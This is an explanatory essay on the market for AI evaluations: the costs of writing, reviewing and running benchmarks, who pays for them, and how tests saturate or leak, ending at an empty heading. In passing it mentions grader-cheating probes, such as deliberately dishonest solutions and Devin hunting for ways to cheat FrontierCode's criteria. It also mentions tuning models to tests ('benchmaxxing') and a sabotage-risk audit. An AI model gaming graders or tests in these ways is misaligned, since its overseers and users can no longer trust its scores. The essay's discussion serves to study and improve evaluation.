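# Who pays for high-quality AI evaluations: costs, buyers and the market for good tests

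## AI evaluations and who might pay for them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. AI developers, the companies that train AI models, quote evaluation results when they release a model. Their customers consult the results when choosing a model, and regulators increasingly rely on them. Someone has to write these tests, check them, run them and replace them when they stop being informative. For the most advanced systems, this work requires scarce experts and a lot of computing, and it is unclear who will keep paying for it.

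Test results have influenced AI funding for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) partly attributes a long slump in funding to a 1987 speech-recognition test from DARPA, the US defence research agency, on which the most advanced AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods. Interest returned after a neural network beat its rivals in 2012 on ImageNet, a test of image classification.

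### One test from start to finish

FrontierCode is a coding test from Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent called Devin. It measures whether a software project's maintainer, the person who decides which outside contributions to accept, would accept an AI's change, whereas most coding tests check whether a program works. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers of open-source (freely available) projects wrote the 150 tasks from the code they look after, and spent more than 40 hours on each.

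One task comes from a C++ project called jsonschema, which printed warning messages from many places in its code. The AI model must write a function, LOG_WARNING, that sends every warning to the program's error output, and then use it wherever the code prints a warning. The model also receives the project's guidelines on testing and style. The task's author also writes the grading criteria. Some of these are "blockers", faults that would make a maintainer reject the change. The rest cover qualities such as readability and affect only the size of the score.

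The author then tests the task by writing a deliberately lazy or dishonest solution, to see whether it passes, and then a correct but unusual one, to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality, which should get different scores between 0 and 100%. An experienced lead reviews the result, followed by a Cognition researcher, and for a random sample of tasks the researchers solve the problem themselves. Most tasks go back for revision several times.

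Ordinary software tests grade whatever a program can check, and an AI language model judges the softer qualities against written instructions. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed the jsonschema task. When a warning ran over several lines, it sent the first line through the new function and the others straight to the error output. The maintainer had made this a blocker because, although users would have seen the right text, parts of the warning would go to different places if someone later changed where the function sends its output.

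Cognition ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort, averaged the runs, and published each model's result at its best level. In June 2026 Opus 4.8 led on the 50 hardest tasks with 13.4%. The leaderboard is public, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* republishes the scores for people who follow AI progress. Lu and colleagues expect developers, businesses and researchers to rely on the scores. Cognition can use them too. The Information reports that Devin runs partly on other companies' models, so Cognition needs to know which of them write good code.

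### Benchmarks and what can go wrong with them

FrontierCode is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Each task is called an item, like a question on an exam.

A test is valid to the extent that its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, takes its items from real problems in 12 open-source projects, and a model passes an item if its fix passes a set of software tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some of those tests were so specific that they could reject correct fixes, so failing such an item does not show that a model was unable to fix the bug. High scores can also mislead. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an independent evaluator (an organisation that builds or runs tests on AI systems made by others), in which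 models with high scores on benchmarks of this type often wrote changes that maintainers would not have accepted. Validity therefore depends on how people use a score. The same result may be good evidence that a model can repair isolated bugs but poor evidence that it can look after a codebase.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so alike that it no longer separates them. An item that every system solves, or that every system fails, doesn't show which system is better. Harder items can spread the scores out again. Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the test above scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on its harder October successor, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

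Contamination occurs when a system is trained on the test items, or close variants of them, which inflates its score. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes an early case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, but none of ten recent ones. It had most likely memorised the old answers.

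The usual defence is a held-out set, a group of test items that the evaluator keeps secret from the developers whose systems it tests. For this reason, Cognition has no current plans to release FrontierCode's tasks. But most commercial models run on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the items there, and the developer could store them. Truong and colleagues separate a benchmark's content (the questions, the answer keys and the rules for adding up marks) from its design (the ability it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does so). An evaluator can keep the content secret and still publish the design.

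### Three products under one name

People use the word "evaluation" for products with different buyers and different reasons for buying.

One type of evaluation is the public benchmark, whose scores, and sometimes test items, are open to everyone. Nearly all of its usefulness comes from many people referring to the same measure.

A private evaluation serves a single client. A developer may want to find a model's weak points before release. A bank may want to know how three rival models handle its own software, which no public benchmark contains. The client pays for a test that fits its own problem, and often for secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators typically work under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see.

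An audit supports a claim about safety or compliance with a law or standard. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a particular statement is true. Their proposed audit of a leading AI developer combines the two and rests on deep access to unpublished company information. An auditor might read internal records, interview staff and examine how the company protects its models from theft, none of which a benchmark covers. The auditor delivers a reasoned opinion that others can rely on, but a change to the system can make parts of that opinion misleading within days or weeks. An early example is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels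 of assurance.

The distinction affects any estimate of demand, because a buyer of one kind of evaluation may not pay for another. A developer that pays a lot for private tests of an unreleased model has not shown that it would fund a public benchmark, on which its rivals might do better. Similarly, a law that requires audits does not create customers for a leaderboard.

### The possible payers

AI developers have the most direct interest in evaluations. They want to know where their models fall short, whether a change in training helped, and how their models compare with competitors'. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) present the argument that developers should also bear most of the cost, since they gain the most from advanced AI. But they add that an evaluator that depends on developers for income has a reason to please them.

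Companies choosing a model want to know which one will do their work reliably at an acceptable price, but they often cannot judge this themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) likens AI capability to what economists call a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot directly assess, like a mechanic's diagnosis. Benchmark scores serve as a substitute for the buyer's own assessment.

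Investors want to know which developers are ahead and what hidden risks they would take on by buying shares. Dave and colleagues observe that capital tends to flow to developers with high scores, which gives developers another reason to care about scores. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Fortune that investors may come to demand safety audits before making very large investments.

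Insurers cannot price a policy without knowing how likely a failure is and how much it would cost. Some exclude AI-related harm altogether, but the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, has donated to AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money when the assessment is wrong.

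Governments want to know whether a system endangers the public, whether its developer has obeyed the law and, when they are buying it, whether it works. They see little of this directly. According to Dave and colleagues, regulators act on published scores, technical reports, audits, incident reports and news coverage.

Philanthropies mostly want to learn about dangers that customers have no commercial reason to measure, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, where most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that philanthropies, along with companies and governments, fund the outside evaluations that developers cite when they release models.

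These interests partly overlap. A single public score is useful to a developer, a customer and an investor, so each can reasonably wait for one of the others to pay for it, and the evaluation may go unfunded.

### A published test as a public good

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and its supplier cannot easily keep out those who do not pay. The second property, non-excludability, makes public goods hard to sell, since few people will pay for what they can get for free.

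For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts in the relevant occupations compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI then published 220 of the tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which studies how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, based its results on those tasks. Snorkel AI, a data company, added annotations to them and wrote 83 further tasks for other occupations. OpenAI had no fewer tasks as a result, but it could not charge for their use because the files were public.

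Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the consequence into a small model. Let V be the value to society of a test with validity B, let I be the amount invested in it, and let C be the cost of that investment. Society as a whole does best by investing until the next unit of investment adds exactly as much value as it costs:

V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private builder collects only a share α of the value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and so stops earlier, where

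α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The builder's appropriability, α, is the share of a test's value that the builder can collect. As an invented example, suppose one more round of expert review would cost $100,000 and be worth a total of $300,000 to the people who rely on the test. A builder who can collect a fifth of that value would receive $60,000 and would skip the review, although it is worth three times its cost.

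The model predicts a shortfall but not its size, because nobody has measured α. It also treats α as fixed, although a builder has some control over it. Cognition withholds its tasks but publishes the scores, so it can keep others from using the test while still letting everyone read the results. If an evaluator reports only to one client, the public learns nothing. Publishing everything, as OpenAI did with the 220 tasks, benefits the most people but leaves the builder with the least to sell. It also has a drawback that a textbook public good does not. A thousand laboratories can use the same files without interfering with one another, but open files can end up in the next model's training data.

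Some builders also profit indirectly from a free benchmark, through publicity or what they learn about their own product. These benefits can distort the test. Esposito and Zhang point out that whoever controls a benchmark can choose items that suit their own systems. They expect too few independent tests and too many flattering ones.

### What a durable market needs

A lasting market for AI tests needs enough buyers, paying enough for long enough, to cover the cost of a valid test and its replacement. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. Thousands of people may read about a famous benchmark without anyone paying for it. A few large developers may pay well for a year and then build their own tests. A test may sell steadily but saturate before its builder recovers the cost, or it may only cover its own cost and leave nothing to fund the harder version that must replace it.

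Grants or taxes can fund tests without a market of paying customers, and companies that sell something else can produce them as a sideline. In January 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that governments might bear some of new evaluators' costs and legal risks for two to four years, then only supervise the main organisations and reward good work. That plan depends on evaluators having paying customers by the time public funding declines.

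## What a good test costs to build and run

Builders of AI tests rarely publish their budgets. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers, is an exception. Its 2025 benchmark, the AI Productivity Index (APEX), covers work in investment banking, management consulting, law and primary medical care. Mercor reported spending more than $500,000 on 200 tasks, or about $2,500 each. Most of that presumably paid for people's time, which a builder buys once per version of a test. Running the test takes computing, which someone has to pay for again whenever a new model comes out.

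### Recruiting, writing and review

According to *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), Mercor interviewed candidates to write the tasks for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the best of them to take a one- to two-hour test of their ability to write tasks and marking criteria. Seventy-six people, with an average of 7.25 years' experience, went on to contribute at least one task. Mercor's website advertised average pay of $81 an hour, and more than $200 for senior specialists. At those rates, $2,500 buys between 12 and 31 hours of work. The true number is probably lower, since the total may also cover Mercor's own staff and software.

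Besides the question, a contributor must supply source documents and grading criteria. In one published example, the AI model must write a memorandum about a musician's estate for a law firm whose client is her surviving spouse and sole heir. The task comes with eight source documents and 22 pass-or-fail criteria. One criterion requires the memorandum to conclude that the musician's albums were not "works made for hire", even though her contract described them that way. APEX tasks have 29 criteria on average. When suitable documents, such as patient records, were not freely available, contributors created them.

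Reviewers approved or rejected each task before its contributor wrote the criteria, then reviewed the criteria too. Contributors started 300 tasks and reviewers accepted 200, so the cost of each accepted task includes half the cost of a failed one. Checking the question first limits the waste, because contributors don't write 29 criteria for a task that fails the first review.

Review can take almost as long as writing. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests AI judges, which are models that decide whether an AI agent has done what its instructions required. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. Professionals designed pairs of nearly identical computer tasks and recorded long sequences of actions, all without help from AI. This took four hours per task, and the remaining stages took another 3.15. The total was 6,077.5 hours, against an estimate of 1,960.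 *AgentHorizon* attributes the overrun to extra rounds of review. But designing and recording the tasks alone took 3,400 hours, so the plan must also have assumed quicker writing or fewer tasks.

The most laborious way to review a task is to solve the whole thing without seeing the answer. Lu and colleagues did this for only a sample of FrontierCode's tasks.

### Human baselines

A human baseline measures how well people do on the same tasks. Without one, it is hard to know whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a competent professional's.

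Many builders do not measure a human baseline. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests AI agents on gathering information from the web and presenting it in documents, reports no controlled baseline. It estimates that having one person attempt each of 110 tasks would take three hours per task and cost $4,950 at $15 an hour. Professionals cost far more. An APEX task takes an expert 3.5 hours on average, so one attempt at each of the 200 tasks would cost about $57,000 at Mercor's average advertised rate, and $140,000 at $200 an hour. One attempt per task would still give little information about how much professionals differ from one another.

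Longer tasks make the problem worse. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, allows up to eight hours per task, and its baseline comes from 71 attempts by experts, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, models must rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild one of them, a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a near-perfect version in 14 hours for $251. The model was clearly faster, but the human estimate is too wide to tell by how much.

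### Scoring and error checks

Answers that a program can check are the cheapest to score. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, accepts only numbers and other exact mathematical objects. A script compares each submission with the known solution (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). This makes marking almost free but the problems harder to write, because each needs a single checkable answer that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing.

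A legal memorandum has no single correct answer to check against. For APEX, three AI models mark every criterion and the majority decides. Fennelly and colleagues compared the majority's marks with experts' marks on one model's responses and found 89% agreement. Each AI judge on its own agreed with the experts between 87.7% and 88.4% of the time, so tripling the marking raised agreement by about one percentage point.

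The choice of judge can affect the budget more than the number of judges. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, requires agents to replicate 20 research papers. Hugging Face estimates that running one agent on it costs about $8,000 and that marking the results with a small model, o3-mini, costs $1,320. Marking with a larger model, o1, would cost around $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice as much as the run itself.

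Tests also contain mistakes. When Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems, about 1 in 20 needed correcting. Reviewing a sample is a cheap way to estimate the error rate, but finding all the errors means reviewing every problem again. Epoch AI planned to expand both its expert reviews and its error bounties, which are payments to people who find mistakes. Some checks cost very little, such as testing an agent that does nothing. On the original airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, such an agent passed 38% of the time.

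### Cost estimates for other tests

For FrontierMath there is an outsider's estimate in place of a budget. Working from Epoch AI's job advertisements, an online commenter assumed payments of $300 to $1,000 per problem, about $100,000 for a project leader and 1,000 problems. The low case is simply

$100,000 + 1,000 × $300 = $400,000

The high case uses the top payment, adds three months' base pay for 60 contractors and 50% for overheads, and comes to about $2 million. The assumed number of problems looks too high, since Besiroglu and colleagues write of "hundreds". With 300 problems, the number OpenAI commissioned, the same calculation gives roughly $190,000 to $1.1 million.

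Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, offered prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. That is an average of $200 for each of the test's 2,500 questions, though most won no prize. The total excludes the cost of the organisers' staff.

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate with low to medium confidence that OpenAI's GDPval cost $566,296 to write. That would be about $430 for each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set.

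Local wages make a large difference to the cost of building a test. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work in China, 39 qualified experts wrote questions from real legal documents. Each question took about three hours and cost an estimated 100 RMB or slightly more (around $14).

| Test | Cost per item | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| APEX | About $2,500 | Total reported by Mercor |
| FrontierMath | $300 to $1,000 paid to the author | Outsider's estimate from job advertisements |
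| GDPval | About $430 | Estimate by Wan and colleagues |
| Humanity's Last Exam | $200 in prizes | Prize pool only |
| *PLawBench* | About $14 | Builders' estimate of labour cost |
| FrontierCode | More than 40 hours | Builders' figure, with no dollar total |
| *AgentHorizon* | 7.15 hours | Builders' record |

These figures cover different things, so a precise ranking would be misleading. Hours and wages seem to account for most of the variation. At Mercor's average rate, the maintainers' time on FrontierCode's 150 tasks would have cost $486,000, close to the reported total for APEX.

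### What scarce expertise adds

Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because so few people can write questions that the best models fail. They use data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work, on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. For each person, they calculate the premium that the platform pays per hour over the person's main job. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, they find that this premium is about 28 percentage points higher in the hardest quarter of tasks than in the easiest. For example, someone who earns $100 an hour in their main job and would get $105 an hour for an easy task would get about $133 for a hard one.

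These pay data do not show that better-paid work produced more valid tests, and a highly paid expert can still write an ambiguous question. The data also cover work other than writing tests, such as producing training material. The underlying wage study is an unpublished manuscript, and micro1 sells this kind of labour, so it benefits if buyers believe good evaluators are rare.

Even at face value, 28 points is small compared with the other differences in cost. A FrontierCode task took at least 13 times as many hours as a *PLawBench* question. If the hardest items are much more expensive, it is probably because they take longer, fail review more often and need people whose ordinary pay is high.

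### Running the models

The cost of running one model on a test is roughly

number of items × attempts per item × cost of one attempt

plus the cost of marking. For a multiple-choice question, an attempt is one short answer. An agent may make hundreds of calls to the model in a single attempt.

Hugging Face reports that 21,730 runs (each one attempt at one task) for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000. They covered nine models on nine benchmarks and averaged under $2 each, but costs vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examines a later, larger set of the leaderboard's results, which cost about $46,000 in total. Testing one agent on 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163 and a maximum of $1,600. The most expensive pass through GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost $2,829.

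Tests from later in 2026 cost more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a faulty climate analysis. The estimated cost of one attempt at each task ranged from about $285 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The total for all 15 models was about $56,000, more than the leaderboard's whole bill. These estimates use list prices and ignore discounts for text that a model has already processed, so the actual bills may have been lower.

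Most of this money went to tasks that the models never solved, which accounted for between 83% and 99% of each model's spending. A stuck agent can continue until its time runs out, and later hours are more expensive because each step resends the history of all the earlier steps. The third hour took 51% of the total. Stopping after one hour would have saved about four-fifths of the money and left GPT-6 Astra in first place, so the shorter test would have been good enough for a buyer who only wants to know which model is best. But it would have missed the 42% of successes that came after the first hour, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would have dropped from eighth place to thirteenth.

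Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The savings to evaluators are limited because people mostly want results for the newest models, which often do better the more an evaluator spends on running them. Cottier suggests that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

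The independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes each model's average cost per task across its set of benchmarks. In June 2026, the average was $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September, it put Fable 5.1 at $3.76, 20% more than its predecessor, because the new model wrote about 1.7 times as much. The figure would have been about $5.16 if Anthropic had not cut its price for reused text.

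### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

Evaluators can often save money by dropping items. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests that Stanford released in 2022, cost about $100,000 to run on 30 models. Researchers later found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group cut MMLU from 14,000 multiple-choice questions to 100 and still estimated models' scores with an error of about 2%.

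This works because many questions in a large test add little or no information about which model is better. In item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many human exams, a simple measure of the information in an item is

p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the test-taker solves it. The value is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. It is 0.21 when p is 0.3 or 0.7, and below 0.05 when p is 0.95.

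Ndzomga applied this to agents by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserved the rankings. Hugging Face puts the saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5. This is much smaller than for older tests, partly because agent benchmarks usually start with dozens or hundreds of tasks rather than thousands of questions. Each remaining task also still requires a long, expensive run whose result may vary between attempts. The method doesn't work for some tests, such as SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, which had only four tasks in the middle range.

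The shorter tests are also less useful for some purposes. In Ndzomga's experiments, the order of the agents remained fairly stable when the software around the model changed, but predictions of their full scores became much less accurate. The order may be all a company needs to choose between two agents, but a regulator checking whether a model has passed a fixed danger threshold needs the score and would have to pay for the full test. Someone also has to run the full test on enough agents to find out which tasks fall in the middle range.

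### Repeated runs

The same model can give different answers to the same question each time it is run. When Fennelly and colleagues ran each APEX task three times, the highest and lowest scores differed by 11.9 percentage points on average. Averaging more runs reduces this noise, but only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

*Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) describes a second version of Mercor's benchmark with 400 tasks, each run eight times. This raised the number of runs needed to test one model from 600 to 3,200. Hugging Face calculates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Repeated runs can greatly change the result for users who need an agent to work every time. In one τ-bench experiment, performance fell from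 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs.

Long tasks limit how often a test can be repeated. FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark, has 34 tasks and runs each five times, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. A run can last 20 hours, so testing one model can take up to 3,400 hours of agent time. The most expensive MirrorCode run that Epoch AI mentions took 19 days and cost $2,600. More repeats would make either benchmark's results more precise for its own tasks, but would not show how well those tasks represent software work in general.

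### Items written or checked by AI

AI has made test items much cheaper to produce. *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep track of what others know, reports a cost of $0.74 to generate one task. Automatic checks reject most candidates, so each task kept takes about 13 attempts and costs $9.70, still a tiny fraction of what Mercor paid.

Published costs can leave out discarded material. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, lists $1,610.61 in model charges for 144 cases, or about $11 each. Its builders prepared material for 720 cases and kept a fifth of it. If the discarded material cost the same per case, the total was about $8,000, or $56 for each case in the final test. Claude Opus 4.8 did the work at every stage of building the test, which was then used to compare Claude Opus 5 with other companies' models, so the items may favour Anthropic's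 models.

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes 242 coding tasks that AI agents built from records of people programming with AI. Each task took 1.77 hours of machine work, including work on discarded candidates, which the paper compares with 40 hours of human work for a FrontierCode task. Creating and calibrating the tests that grade the answers accounted for 58% of the text the agents processed, and writing the tasks and criteria accounted for 32%.

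Wan and colleagues built an AI-written alternative to GDPval that covers far more occupations, and they estimate that its items cost less than $1,000. Its results predict models' GDPval scores in each occupation better than general benchmarks do. But they concede that GDPval's published tasks are better, because they are closer to what workers deliver and test abilities such as using tools. On 20 work activities for which they had both real users' questions and AI-written ones, the two sets ranked models similarly but far from identically, with an average correlation of 0.67.

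Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 offers a more direct comparison because it contains both kinds of task. People designed the original 46 tasks individually. For each of 30 new ones, Li and colleagues ran an existing scientific or engineering program under various settings. The agent sees some of the results and must write a program that behaves the same way, which is then marked against results kept secret. Because the original program supplies the correct answers, no expert has to work them out. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of these 30 tasks, but only 13 of the other 47 (the original 46 and one other addition). Of the 24 tasks that no model solved, 20 were among those 47. The automated method produced sound tasks cheaply, but the best model is already close to solving them all.

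AI can also check what people write. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), more than 50 industry experts wrote tasks from their own jobs. An AI agent audited each draft and tried to complete the task itself. Two randomly chosen people then reviewed the draft in full, and both had to accept it. Lu and colleagues had Cognition's agent Devin look for ways to cheat FrontierCode's marking criteria. Both projects used the AI check in addition to human review, so it probably improved the tests more than it cut their cost. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) automated everything except a final human quality check. It still stopped at 40 tasks, citing the time and model charges needed to build and run more.

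### Do better tests cost more?

Some improvements to a test are cheap. Correcting an answer already known to be wrong takes little work, and a bounty pays only for errors that people find. Running a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing and can expose a broken scoring rule. Calculating a margin of error from existing results is nearly free, but narrowing it costs more.

Evaluators can also learn more from runs they have already paid for by scoring them better. The average score on the 30 automated tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 0.221 with all-or-nothing marking and 0.653 with credit for partial progress. Partial credit distinguished agents that had nearly finished from those that had achieved little. Hugging Face suggests that developers, academics and auditors, who often pay separately for almost the same runs, could save money by sharing detailed records of them.

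Realism and difficulty are harder to get cheaply. Cognition reports that FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier coding benchmark. This is Cognition's own figure, and the two tests differ in more than the hours spent on them, but it fits the view that careful expert work makes scores more accurate. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that costs about half as much to run because it doesn't execute the agents' code. This version tests whether an agent can write the code for an experiment, but not whether the experiment reproduces the paper's results.

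## How tests lose their value

Even an expensive test may not stay useful for long. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast, host Anson Ho estimates that most benchmarks saturate within months and that very good ones last a year or two. Better models are part of the reason, but so are three problems that need different remedies: items leak, developers train for the format, and mistakes in the answer key begin to matter more.

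### Four ways a test wears out

Even a sound test can lose its value once the best models score near its maximum. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared at the end of 2023, and Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, dates its saturation to the winter of 2025. That was a long time for an AI benchmark to remain useful. Burnham points to the effort that went into checking the questions. Several experts reviewed each one, and specialists in other sciences tried to answer it.

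The answers to a test can be public before the test is written. Builders of coding tests often take problems from public software projects, so the correct fixes may already be in a model's training data.

A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing any of its items. A developer that knows a test consists of bug reports from Python projects can produce thousands of similar exercises and train the model on them. Replacing the test's items with new ones in the same format would solve the problem of leaked items but would not prevent this kind of tuning. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the word "benchmaxxing" for the extreme case, in which a developer pursues high scores while its models lag at the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

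Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5 of a test's 100 items have wrong answer keys. When the best model scores 20%, those items account for 5 of its 80 failures. When it scores 90%, they account for half of its failures, and at 95% they account for all of them. Builders make this worse when they keep only the questions that current models get wrong, because a model can appear to fail a question when the answer key is wrong. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, and it blamed the incentives used to build the test (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*).

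### A formula for an item's usefulness

Esposito and Zhang put the first three kinds of wear into one formula for d, an item's power to separate the best models:

d = f(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best current models, measured on the same scale. The function f is highest when the two are equal and falls when the item is much easier or much harder. Exposure, z, runs from 0 to 1 and covers leaked items, published variants and tuning to the test's format or scoring rule. The formula has no term for a wrong answer key.

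The table shows one item of difficulty 6 across three generations of models. All the numbers are invented, and f(x) = 1/(1 + x²), a simple curve that peaks at zero.

| Generation | Ability c | θ − c | f(θ − c) | Exposure z | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Second | 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Third | 9 | −3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

The item is of little use at first because almost every model fails it. It is most useful in the second generation, although some exposure has already reduced its value from 1.0 to 0.70. By the third generation its value is 0.04, and perfect secrecy would have raised that only to 0.10.

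Esposito and Zhang define the validity of the whole test, B, as the sum of its items' values, weighted by importance. In their model the random error in a score has a variance proportional to 1/B², so halving a test's validity quadruples the variance. The formula is useful for separating the causes, but because they do not estimate f or z from real tests, nobody can use it to predict when a particular test will expire.

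### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is. They collected candidate benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and from widely cited papers. They kept 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them widely used, with clear scoring rules and up-to-date leaderboards. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties, along with the scores of the five best-performing models.

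Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of items, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

and the index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The index, S, approaches 1 as the gap between the best and fifth-best models shrinks. On a hypothetical 400-item test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the standard error is about 0.10, R is 0.39 and S is 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues class an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 70% instead, S would be 0.07.

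By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, including 14 in the very high group, at 0.9 or above. That count depends on a debatable choice of formula and is less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks by saturation. The usual formula for a standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. This makes chance look more important than it would under the usual formula. With n, the index for the invented test above falls from 0.86 to 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to n on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92).

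Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those over five years old and 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. That difference is not statistically significant on its own, but when all the properties were analysed together, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with the number of items partly follows from the index, since more items mean a smaller standard error. The 42.9% figure is probably the more worrying one for someone deciding whether to pay for a new test, because it means that many tests can no longer rank the leading models within two years of release. Benchmarks written by experts did somewhat better than others of similar age.

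### Why secrecy does not prevent saturation

Many builders keep their test items secret, hoping the test will last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they warn builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large difference, so secrecy may still help.

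The item formula suggests why the belief may be wrong. Secrecy keeps z low by preventing leaks, but it doesn't affect c, the models' ability. It also does little to stop developers from tuning their models to the test once they know what sort of question to expect. Rising ability is less of a problem for human exams, since each year's candidates are about as able as the last.

Secrecy affects what people can conclude from a high score. When a model does well on items it cannot have seen, the most likely explanation is that it has the ability being tested. A private test may therefore give better evidence than a public one, even if it saturates just as quickly.

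### FrontierMath Tier 4

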